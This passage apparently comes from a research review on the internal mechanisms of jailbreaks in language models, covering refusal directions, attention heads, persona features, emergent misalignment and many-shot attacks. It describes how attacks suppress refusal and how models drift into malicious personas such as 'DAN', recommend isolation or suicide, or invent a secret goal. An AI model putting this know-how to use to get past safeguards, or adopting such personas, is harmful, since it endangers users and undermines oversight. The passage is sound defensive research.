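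The difference between adding and removing weakens the conclusion from the jailbreak vectors. On most of the models, subtracting a jailbreak vector restores refusal, but almost any refusal-related direction can do that. So one attack's vector could stop another attack even if the two suppressed refusal along different directions. The steering test shows that the same intervention can stop different attacks, which is weaker evidence that the attacks share a cause.

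### Random shifts can imitate jailbreaks

An attack might even be able to avoid refusal by moving the model's activations in almost any direction. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 32,507 prompts on Vicuna 7B, including harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks from seven attack methods. In maps of the model's activations, the harmful requests formed a contained cluster, and the jailbreaks mostly fell outside it. The researchers proposed that the model recognizes harm only inside a closed "safety boundary".

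To test the idea, they replaced the jailbreak with a random shift. They moved the activation a of a harmful request to

a + d·u,

where u is a random direction of length 1 and d is the distance. With no shift, the model's defences held for more than 99% of requests. As d increased, they failed more often at each of the four layers tested, with a steep drop over a narrow range. At the lowest layer this range was roughly 10 to 20. Deeper layers needed larger shifts.

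A random shift hardly moves the activation along the refusal direction. Vicuna's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with any given direction. A random shift of length 20 would therefore change the refusal component by only about 0.3.

But the shift could still weaken the refusal component's effect, because each layer rescales activations before using them. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a refusal component of 4, so its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.4. Adding a shift of length 20, perpendicular to both the activation and the refusal direction, increases the length to about 22.4 and reduces the cosine to about 0.18. The refusal component is still 4, but it makes up a much smaller share of the rescaled activation that the next layer uses.

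If jailbreaks work like this, any internal state outside a boundary is a failure state. Different attacks could then lead to very different states, and a list of known ones would not help a defender much. But real attacks are clearly less random, since the jailbreak vectors were much more similar to one another than random vectors would be.

Random shifts may also do general damage to the model, which can look like a successful jailbreak. For example, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that switching off attention in the first layers of a small Qwen model removed every refusal phrase from its output, but the model was producing gibberish rather than complying. The researchers noticed this only when they read the responses. In Ball and colleagues' experiment, random vectors disrupted successful jailbreaks, so large random shifts may interfere with whatever the model was going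 to do, whether refusing or complying.

Gao and colleagues tested only one model, which is easy to attack, but their large sample revealed a problem with earlier studies. Those studies often used about 100 prompts of each type, and samples that small can make attacks seem to share an internal state when they don't. In one such set-up, most jailbreak activations seemed to lie among those of harmless prompts. When Gao and colleagues added thousands more prompts, half of the jailbreak activations lay among those of harmful prompts.

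### One mechanism or several

Several studies from 2026 look at the components that produce refusal, especially attention heads. Yin, Han and Li (2026) make the best case for a single mechanism in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They paired harmful requests that a model refused with attack versions that succeeded, and measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction. Only 378 of about 10,000 attack attempts produced a usable pair for Llama 2 7B, and only 176 did for Llama 3 8B.

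Successful attacks suppressed some attention heads in the early layers, while certain heads in the middle layers stayed active or became more active. Even with no attack in the prompt, suppressing just eight of the early heads was enough to raise compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 95%. Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also use other pathways. They pooled suffixes, refined prompts, many-shot prompts and other methods when they classified the heads, so a head could count as suppressed even if one method did not suppress it.

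*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that none of the 336 attention heads in a small Qwen model was individually necessary for refusal. This is compatible with the eight-head result if several heads do overlapping work, but the experiments used different models.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, compared seven attacks on five models, keeping the methods separate. For each model, the researchers identified the head that contributes most to words of refusal and the head that contributes most to words of agreement, then measured how active both were before the model began its reply. The table gives some of their results for Llama 2 7B. A value of 1 is the average activity on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

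| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-optimized suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Refinement by an attacker model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Evolved templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The attacks measured by He et al. differed in how they affected refusal and agreement, although the paper concludes that all of them suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. Nested stories did both. Suffixes and refined prompts strengthened agreement but left the refusal head fully active, while GPTFuzz suppressed refusal and barely affected agreement. With AutoDAN, the activity of both heads was fairly close to its level for a request that the model refuses.

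AutoDAN can still succeed because a model can switch from refusing to helping partway through a reply. In an example that the researchers traced word by word, the refusal head was active as the model began to refuse. The head's activity then faded, and the model went on to help. A measurement taken before the first word would not have detected the failure.

How an attack changes the model's internal state also depends on the target model. GPTFuzz cut the refusal head's activity to 0.28 on Llama 2 7B but left it at 1.00 on Vicuna 7B, although Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama and the heads are in the same places. The attacks still had some structure in common. The more an attack shifted the two heads in the expected directions, the more harmless its prompts scored on a probe, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 on the five models.

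The suffix result is consistent with the evidence that suffixes weaken the refusal direction. Many components contribute to that direction, so their combined contribution can fall while one head stays active.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a similar variety of routes by separating harmfulness from refusal, two signals that a single refusal direction can combine. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the formatting token after it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular in late layers.

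Chua and colleagues then compared three kinds of attack at layer 27. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. Prompts refined by an attacker model suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both signals and ended up close to harmless prompts. The three kinds of attack occupied separate regions of the plane defined by the two signals, and the researchers found similar patterns in a Qwen model.

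The refined prompts are the clearest counterexample to the idea that every successful attack lowers refusal before the reply begins. He and colleagues found much the same for this method on Llama 2, using a different measurement. The comparison covers only three attacks, at a layer where the harmfulness and refusal signals are especially distinct. The choice of layer could also explain why the jailbreak vectors looked so similar. Ball and colleagues took them from middle layers, and if the two signals are still aligned there, attacks that suppress different signals would appear to do the same thing.

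Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, propose that attacks route the computation around safety features, which stay active. The evidence is weak. Only 4 of their 30 attacks on Llama 2 succeeded, and the correlation between rerouting and success was 0.46. They also compared each attack with a harmless prompt that asked for something else, so some of the rerouting may reflect the different request. When they switched off the three features that had increased most in each successful attack, all four attacks still succeeded.

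The results of many of these comparisons could depend on which token is measured. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that the activations with the largest causal effect on refusal come shortly after the harmful content, for example at a question mark, and that the effect weakens by the end of the prompt. Ball, Kirch, Gao, He and their colleagues all measured at the last token of the instruction or prompt. Whether attacks look alike at that token might not show whether they interfered with the same earlier step.

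Chua and colleagues also measured activations during the reply, when some of the differences had disappeared. The role-play attack and the refined prompts, which had earlier suppressed different signals, now produced activations close to those of ordinary harmful text. The refusal signal had also returned, but too late to stop the reply. Some convergence is expected at this stage, because the model is writing harmful text in both cases and its activations reflect what it writes. Replies to requests disguised as code still formed a separate group, with weaker harmfulness and refusal signals.

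## Whether attacks bring out the same personas

Harmful suggestions that the user didn't ask for are much better evidence of a malicious persona than compliance with harmful requests, because an assistant that simply obeys would have no reason to make them. For example, a model that suggests counterfeiting to someone who only asked for quick ways to earn money has introduced the harm itself, whereas a jailbroken model that explains how to counterfeit money when asked is complying with a harmful request from the user. So if attacks lead to a common persona, different attacks should bring out the same traits even when the user asks for nothing harmful.

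### Complying with everything

OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o to answer every request and removed examples of refusal from its training data. This model comes close to pure compliance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave it 44 test prompts, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

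The helpful-only model scored 7%. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to someone who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, and most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. The model did volunteer harm, but only on a few subjects, and OpenAI had trained it to answer requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. Although it almost never refuses, it showed no general malice across the test prompts.

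### Broad malice from narrow training

Training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can have a different effect, called emergent misalignment, in which the model becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang and colleagues credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

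Wang and colleagues found the same effect with eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. When the model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The helpful-only model became about as malicious as the ordinary one, so emergent misalignment involves more than losing the tendency to refuse.

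GPT-4o had written the wrong answers on instruction, so the training examples might have passed on whatever character it was imitating. To rule this out, the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for inaccurate answers. It too became malicious in many of the subjects tested. A score contains much less information about a character than a written answer does, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

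The model's written reasoning supports this. After being rewarded for wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes called itself a different character, such as a "bad boy", "AntiGPT" or DAN. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", comes from a well-known family of jailbreak prompts. The reward was only a number, so the model must have learned the name earlier. Here harmful training and human-written jailbreaks led to the same character. But the model also used other names, which suggests a group of similar characters rather than a single one.

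Malice may be easier to specify in some models than in others. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice, and the models showed almost no malice. Good behaviour can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the subjects used in training.

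### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation a as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N, plus a constant.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active that direction is at the current token. A feature is a direction together with its activity. Suppose the list contained (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Then, without the constant, the activation (4, 1, 2) from the earlier toy model would be 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0).

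The autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, before the harmful fine-tuning. Only 64 of them could be active at any token. The researchers then narrowed the list to the features that control malice.

| Features left | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|
| 2.1 million | The full list |
| 1,000 | Activity rose most after training on bad data, averaged over nine fine-tuned models |
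| 40 | Produced the strongest malice when added to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength |
| 10 | Produced the strongest malice at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less |

A feature the researchers call the "toxic persona" controlled malice most strongly. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the malicious fine-tuned models largely removed the malice. In pre-training text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

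The researchers selected these features for producing malice, so it is unsurprising that they do. Two other results are more informative. The toxic persona still came 58th out of 2.1 million features when the researchers ranked them by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. Adding it to the original model also made wrong answers more probable in every bad-advice dataset and correct answers less probable in almost every good-advice dataset. This could explain why training activates it, since playing a toxic character is an easy way for the model to predict bad advice.

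The other nine features include several kinds of sarcasm, conflict in fiction, and scathing reviews. Different features also lead to different failures. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while adding a satire feature made it state more falsehoods. Models trained on insecure code tended to mention control over people or violations of privacy, and models trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

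Malicious answers can also occur without the toxic persona. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, the grader marked some answers as misaligned, but the toxic persona feature was barely active. Many of those answers were close to incoherent. A researcher who compared only the grader's scores might have counted this as the same failure.

### Which jailbreaks activate it

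Wang and colleagues also measured the toxic persona feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from real use and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They had o3-mini identify the persona jailbreaks, which describe a rule-breaking character in detail and tell the model to adopt it. The feature's peak activity was higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

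The researchers had found the feature by studying fine-tuned models, so its strong activation on separate persona jailbreak prompts is good evidence that persona jailbreaks and harmful training have something in common. Other kinds of jailbreaks, including some that presented requests for harmful advice as historical research or part of a story, activated the feature much less, which suggests that jailbreaks in general do not share this connection to harmful training.

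However, the feature's activity doesn't show that the model adopted the character, because the feature responds to text about immoral characters and a persona jailbreak describes one in detail. The comparison also didn't separate prompts that worked from those that failed. All the jailbreaks were prompts that people had used, so the result isn't evidence about gradient-optimized suffixes.

### Characters trained in advance

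Su and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks, but on models they had trained to have a bad character. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in one of three characters. The evil character was malicious, the sycophantic one flattered the user, and the hallucinating one made things up. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each character's answers.

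They then placed 100 harmful requests inside prompts framed to suit the character. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge model found usable harmful content, such as working code or step-by-step instructions.

| Target model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the character | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
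| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on the character | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The prompts almost never worked on the original models, so the attacks depended on a disposition that the researchers had added through fine-tuning. The character did not have to be malicious, since the hallucinating one was nearly as easy to exploit as the evil one on Llama and equally easy on Qwen. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless, and the table has no model fine-tuned on ordinary answers for comparison, so the characters may not account for the whole increase in successful attacks.

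Su and colleagues examined the evil Qwen model's activations using a technique from Anthropic's *persona vectors* research, which identified patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. They found that successful persona-aligned jailbreaks moved activations strongly along the evil direction, while failed direct requests left them near the baseline. They saw the same pattern in a model trained to be evil only when a trigger phrase appeared. Jailbreaks with the trigger succeeded and activated the direction, while requests without it did neither.

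The difference in activations between successful and failed prompts fits the idea of a shared persona, but a simpler possible explanation is that it reflects what the model wrote rather than why it complied. Su and colleagues averaged activations over the model's response, which contains harmful text when a prompt succeeds and is a refusal when it fails. The prompts also differed, since only the successful ones had the persona framing. A fairer comparison would include persona-aligned prompts that failed and attacks that succeeded without a persona. Su and colleagues describe their internal evidence as correlational.

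### A map of characters

A model that leaves its usual persona could adopt one particular character or any of hundreds. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the possible characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and demon, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role. They then represented each role as a point in activation space by averaging the model's activations over the responses that expressed the role well enough.

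They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and reviewer were at one end, and characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, but at least 27% of the way in from either end on each of the next nine.

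Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average across all the roles. It measures how far a model has moved from its normal persona. When they steered models away from the assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life story, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. None of these personas is the malicious character from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

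Leaving the assistant persona makes harm more likely. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant persona sharply reduced the rate of harmful answers, and a defence called activation capping is based on this effect. The steered models usually offered a harmless alternative instead of refusing.

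But distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the researchers had the model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

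Models can also drift away from the assistant persona without any attack, especially in emotional conversations or discussions of AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind. In another, it promised to be an isolated user's companion forever and did not suggest talking to anyone else. Both responses are harmful, but the character is affectionate rather than malicious.

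### An attractor on the safe side

In the same study, a jailbroken model returned to the assistant persona. The jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's activations moved far from the assistant's normal range, and at first it answered every unethical question. Its activations moved back into that range as the user asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. When the user then asked for help obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor".

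This is roughly the reverse of Nardo's conjecture that conversations fall into a badly behaved character and stay there. The refusals and the change in activations are harder to explain if the bad character was only acting politely for a while, though that is possible. This is also only one conversation, and the bad character may have persisted in the runs where Qwen didn't refuse.

The word "attractor" may also be too strong, because practical questions from the user brought the assistant persona back. In about 15,000 messages from simulated users, the content of the latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer would fall on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. This suggests that the current request matters more than the model's previous position. If so, neither the assistant persona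 nor its opposite has much influence on the model once the subject changes. A test with neutral messages after a jailbreak would show whether the model returns to the assistant persona without practical questions to prompt it.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, reports a similar protective effect in fine-tuned models, where features associated with a helpful assistant counteract the malice.

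### The persona selection account

Marks and colleagues propose an explanation for much of this evidence. They suggest that post-training picks out and refines one character, the assistant, from the many a model learned in pre-training, so each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. A programmer who adds a security flaw without being asked is more likely to be malicious than one who doesn't, so training on code with such flaws makes the model treat the assistant as more malicious in general.

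In its strictest form, the account treats training like updating a probability. For n independent examples of the same kind,

odds after training = odds before training × (P(answer | malicious) ÷ P(answer | honest))ⁿ.

Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at one to a million, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to write the flawed code. After six examples the odds are even, and after twelve they are a million to one. This calculation shows how a narrow set of examples could change the assistant's whole character, though real training is less simple, and Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this account goes beyond the evidence.

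The account also predicts that the odds will barely change if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because an honest programmer would write it too and the ratio is then close to 1. Researchers have tested this using a method called inoculation prompting. They trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, and the models did not become broadly malicious. This strongly supports the account, because the answers were the same in both cases and only their implications about the character had changed.

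A prompt can also be evidence about the character, and the model sometimes adds details that the prompt didn't specify. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about hiding a secret goal. Claude continued by describing a goal of making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. The researchers think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from AI characters in the pre-training text. However, this is a single example, and the remark had already specified that there was a secret goal.

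### Suffixes that suggest no character

Gradient-optimized suffixes are a problem for the persona selection account because it's hard to see how gibberish could be evidence that the assistant is a more compliant character.

Marks and colleagues raise this objection and reply that suffixes probably exploit flaws in the underlying model and distort how it portrays the assistant. Once a suffix has made the reply open with agreement, the most plausible continuation is for the assistant to keep complying. They compare this to changing a character's behavior by getting the author drunk.

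The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, since almost any behaviour that doesn't fit a character could count as a flaw in the portrayal. The main point about convergence also still stands, because if the model is still portraying the assistant, only badly, then suffixes do not lead to a malicious persona.

The available measurements agree with this, although none of them tests it directly. Ball and colleagues measured a push away from refusal, which is a change in whether the model refuses, not in who it is portraying. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes a search for suffixes against models given different personas. The personas strongly affected how easily the attacks worked, but for 79.6% of requests, the search produced the same suffix whether or not it took the persona into account. The search may often have kept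 its starting point, so this is only weak evidence that suffixes work independently of character.

### Role-play without villains

Even role-play attacks don't always involve a bad character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four prompts that gave the model professional or academic roles. Across four models and two sets of harmful requests, the prompts lowered refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to at most 10.4%. The persona description contributed less to harmful compliance than the rest of the prompt did.

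They also measured the difference between the models' activations on harmful requests and on matched harmless ones. In successful attacks on AdvBench requests, this difference kept 75% to 80% of its normal strength in late layers while the models processed the request, but only 9% to 14% just before the reply. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had much less effect on the answer. This pattern does not require a malicious persona. Chua and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different role-play attack.

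*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports an experiment that separates persona from refusal more directly. The researchers removed the persona direction that a role-play prompt had added to a model's activations. The attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time, because the model dropped the character but did not start refusing. Strengthening the refusal direction alone cut success to 38.0%, and doing both cut it to 17.5%. So the persona helped the attack, but the loss of refusal did not depend on it. The main experiment used a model with an unusual architecture, and the combined method worked only partially on a transformer, the standard design.

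### Why most attacks don't need a persona

The evidence suggests that harmful fine-tuning and prompts that ask the model to play a bad character bring out a common set of such characters. This finding doesn't extend to prompt attacks in general, because other jailbreaks activate the toxic persona feature less and some role-play attacks succeed with respectable characters.

A likely reason is that the two situations require different changes in the model's behavior. Most of the questions in Wang and colleagues' training data were harmless, but the answers were bad. The model would have refused few of these questions, and an honest, competent assistant would have answered them well, so the model had to adopt a different persona to fit the data. A jailbreak usually starts with a harmful request. An obedient assistant would answer it, so the attack only has to prevent a refusal.

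If this is right, an undirected search should be more likely to find a malicious persona when it can use only harmless questions, because the attacker would then earn a reward only if the model gave harmful answers that the questions didn't ask for. Researchers could also take attack suffixes that already work, add them to Wang and colleagues' 44 test prompts, and measure the toxic persona feature. Malicious answers across unrelated questions would be the first good evidence that gibberish can bring out a persona.

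## What many-shot attacks show

Many-shot attacks put invented examples of an assistant's bad behaviour before the real request. They involve no search, because another model can write the examples in advance. The examples change what the target model is likely to write next, as any earlier text does. Patterns in the resulting failures can't come from an optimizer, but they could come from the examples, which show the target how to misbehave. The most informative experiments therefore show a model one kind of bad behaviour and test for another.

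### The original experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They had a model with no harmlessness training write hundreds of examples. They tested three kinds of bad behaviour: answering harmful requests, giving yes-or-no answers that express malevolent traits such as psychopathy, and insulting users who asked harmless questions. The harmful requests covered violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and regulated content. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B express the malevolent traits.

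Whether examples of one kind of harm led the model to produce another kind depended on how varied the examples were. When the examples covered only discrimination and the final request was about deception, the attack failed. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. Most of the other categories showed the same pattern. This counts against the idea that any bad example pushes a model towards one general failure state, since a long run of discriminatory answers should then have been enough to make the attack work.

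Anil and colleagues also added gradient-optimized suffixes to the examples. A suffix greatly raised the probability of a harmful response when there were no examples, but raised it much less in longer prompts. The researchers suspect that a suffix stops working when the examples move it to a new position. This is a simpler explanation than suffixes and examples weakening the same safeguard, which would also make the second attack add less.

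### The power law

The attack strengthens with the number of examples, n, in a regular way. Averaged over requests,

−log P(harmful response) = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets how unlikely the harmful response is at the start, α sets how fast the examples take effect, and K is a floor. If K is zero and α is 0.5, each doubling of n cuts the left side by 29%. Harmless tasks such as trivia questions follow the same kind of law. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack relies on in-context learning, the model's ordinary ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples.

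Safety training raised C but did not lower α. Training specifically on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples had the same result. An attacker can overcome a higher C with a longer prompt. If C doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples when α is 0.5 and sixteen times as many when α is 0.25.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B but got a different result from training. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to resist the attack, extra examples had much less effect, and on three of four datasets they no longer made the harmful response more likely. The difference may come from the length of the training prompts. The researchers trained on up to 65 examples and tested on up to 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. Training may therefore protect a model mainly at lengths it was trained on. On the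 fourth dataset, the researchers projected that the attack would begin to work again at about 256 examples.

### Later measurements

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that many-shot attacks succeeded 64% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks against Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models were not robust in general, since an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o and 89% of those to Gemini. The paper labels all these figures as results for 32 examples. But its separate test of prompt length gives Llama's 64% rate (63.5% before rounding) at 64 examples, so some of the figures may be each model's highest rate across prompt lengths.

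Adding more examples does not always make the attack more successful. In that test, the success rate against Llama peaked at 64 examples, although the prompts went up to 256. *PANDAS* (2025) also found no consistent improvement from adding examples on models of about this size, and suggests that they retain less of a long prompt than larger models do. These results don't necessarily contradict the power law, which describes the probability of a particular harmful response. The success rate depends on what the model writes, and a model can become more likely to give one harmful answer while still usually refusing.

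Chen and colleagues also recorded how the activation for one harmful request changed as they put more examples before it. They projected the activations onto a plane fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the request was among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily towards the harmless ones with two, four and eight examples, and was on their side with 16. Ball and colleagues found similar shifts with other attacks, from a collection of 26 types that included a few-shot prompt. But a plane chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts can't show whether the activations also moved in other directions. Chen and colleagues did not report what effect harmless examples would have.

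They explain the drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example changes the activations much as a training step on that example would. Their formula doesn't explain why the effect grows with more examples, though, because it averages these changes instead of adding them, and the average of 100 similar steps is about the same size as the average of ten.

### Harm on unrelated questions

If examples in a prompt act like training, bad examples on one narrow subject should cause misbehaviour on others, as happens in emergent misalignment from fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Afonin and colleagues with finding this effect in prompts. Looking for this effect is the most direct test of whether different examples lead to one broad state, because the final questions don't ask for harm.

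Liu and colleagues took eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports and followed them with 64 other questions. They presented the advice either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. A judge counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when given the documents. Presenting the same text as earlier answers raised the rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The effect remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, where the rates were 28.6% and 31.4%. When one user felt isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off their existing social support to force them to adapt.

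Examples of false beliefs, which the researchers chose as a non-harmful comparison, also raised the rate, by 16.4 points. Three different sets of examples led to misbehaviour outside their own subject, which is some evidence for a common state. But the alignment score measures only how bad an answer is, not the way in which it is bad. The advice about isolation was reckless, like the examples, and a model could carry recklessness over to a new subject without becoming malicious. Sorting the misaligned answers by type would show whether the three sets lead to the same behaviour.

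The effect also depends on the model. It was smaller on Grok 4.1, and Liu and colleagues found none on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen 3.5. Smaller open-weight models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. On Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when the prompt included two to eight of them. With more, the effect weakened because the model refused more often.

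A request to continue in the same style raised the rate of misaligned answers from 3.9% to 52.3% when the prompt contained a log of the assistant's answers about finance, and from zero to 68.0% when it contained documents. The same request after harmless advice produced no misaligned answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce this result, since a model that imitates bad advice on request will give bad advice.

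Prompting and fine-tuning may change a model's internals in different ways even when they lead to similar answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts similar to their training data, while models prompted to adopt a bad persona showed no such trend.

### Inferring who is speaking

The Bayesian account treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about who is speaking, just as Marks and colleagues treat training examples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a speaker's values and style tend to persist, so earlier answers help predict later ones. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes the related view that a pre-trained model takes a weighted average over possible characters. On this view, each example shifts weight towards characters who would have given that answer.

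Suppose there are only two characters, one who refuses harmful requests and one who answers them. The odds that the second is speaking start at 1 to 10,000, and each example is 1.1 times as likely to come from the second as from the first. After n examples the odds are

1.1ⁿ ÷ 10,000.

After 50 examples, the probability that the second character is speaking is 1.2%. It reaches about 50% after 97 examples and 95% after 128. If safety training lowered the starting odds to one in a million, the attacker would need 145 examples, instead of 97, to reach 50%.

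Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* when they fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training lowered the model's initial probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back.

The account can also explain why varied examples work better. A third possible character answers requests about discrimination and refuses everything else. Discriminatory answers are equally good evidence for this character and for the one who answers everything, so they don't change which of the two is more likely. If the narrow character was more likely to begin with, the model still refuses a request about deception. Examples from several categories rule out the narrow character, so they would lead to a broad state of compliance, while narrow examples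 would not.

### Where the account fits badly

The constant factor of 1.1 produces the wrong curve. The table compares it with a power law and with a version in which later examples have less effect. All three start near 0.01% and, with constants chosen for illustration, reach about 50% at 97 examples.

| Examples | Constant factor | Weakening evidence | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02% | 0.14% | 5.8% |
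| 32 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 27% |
| 64 | 4.3% | 15% | 42% |
| 128 | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| 256 | over 99.99% | 99.7% | 67% |

If each example multiplies the odds by a constant factor, the first 32 examples do almost nothing and the change then comes suddenly. The slow start isn't a serious problem, because Anil and colleagues saw the power law only after enough examples. The fit is worse at the end of the curve, where −log P falls by a factor of about 190,000 between 128 and 256 examples, compared with about 1.5 under this power law. To match a power law there, each doubling of the number of examples would have to multiply the odds by the same amount, so the two-hundredth example would multiply them by much less than the second.

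Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) let the evidence weaken in this way in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their formula is

log odds = b + γN^s + a·m,

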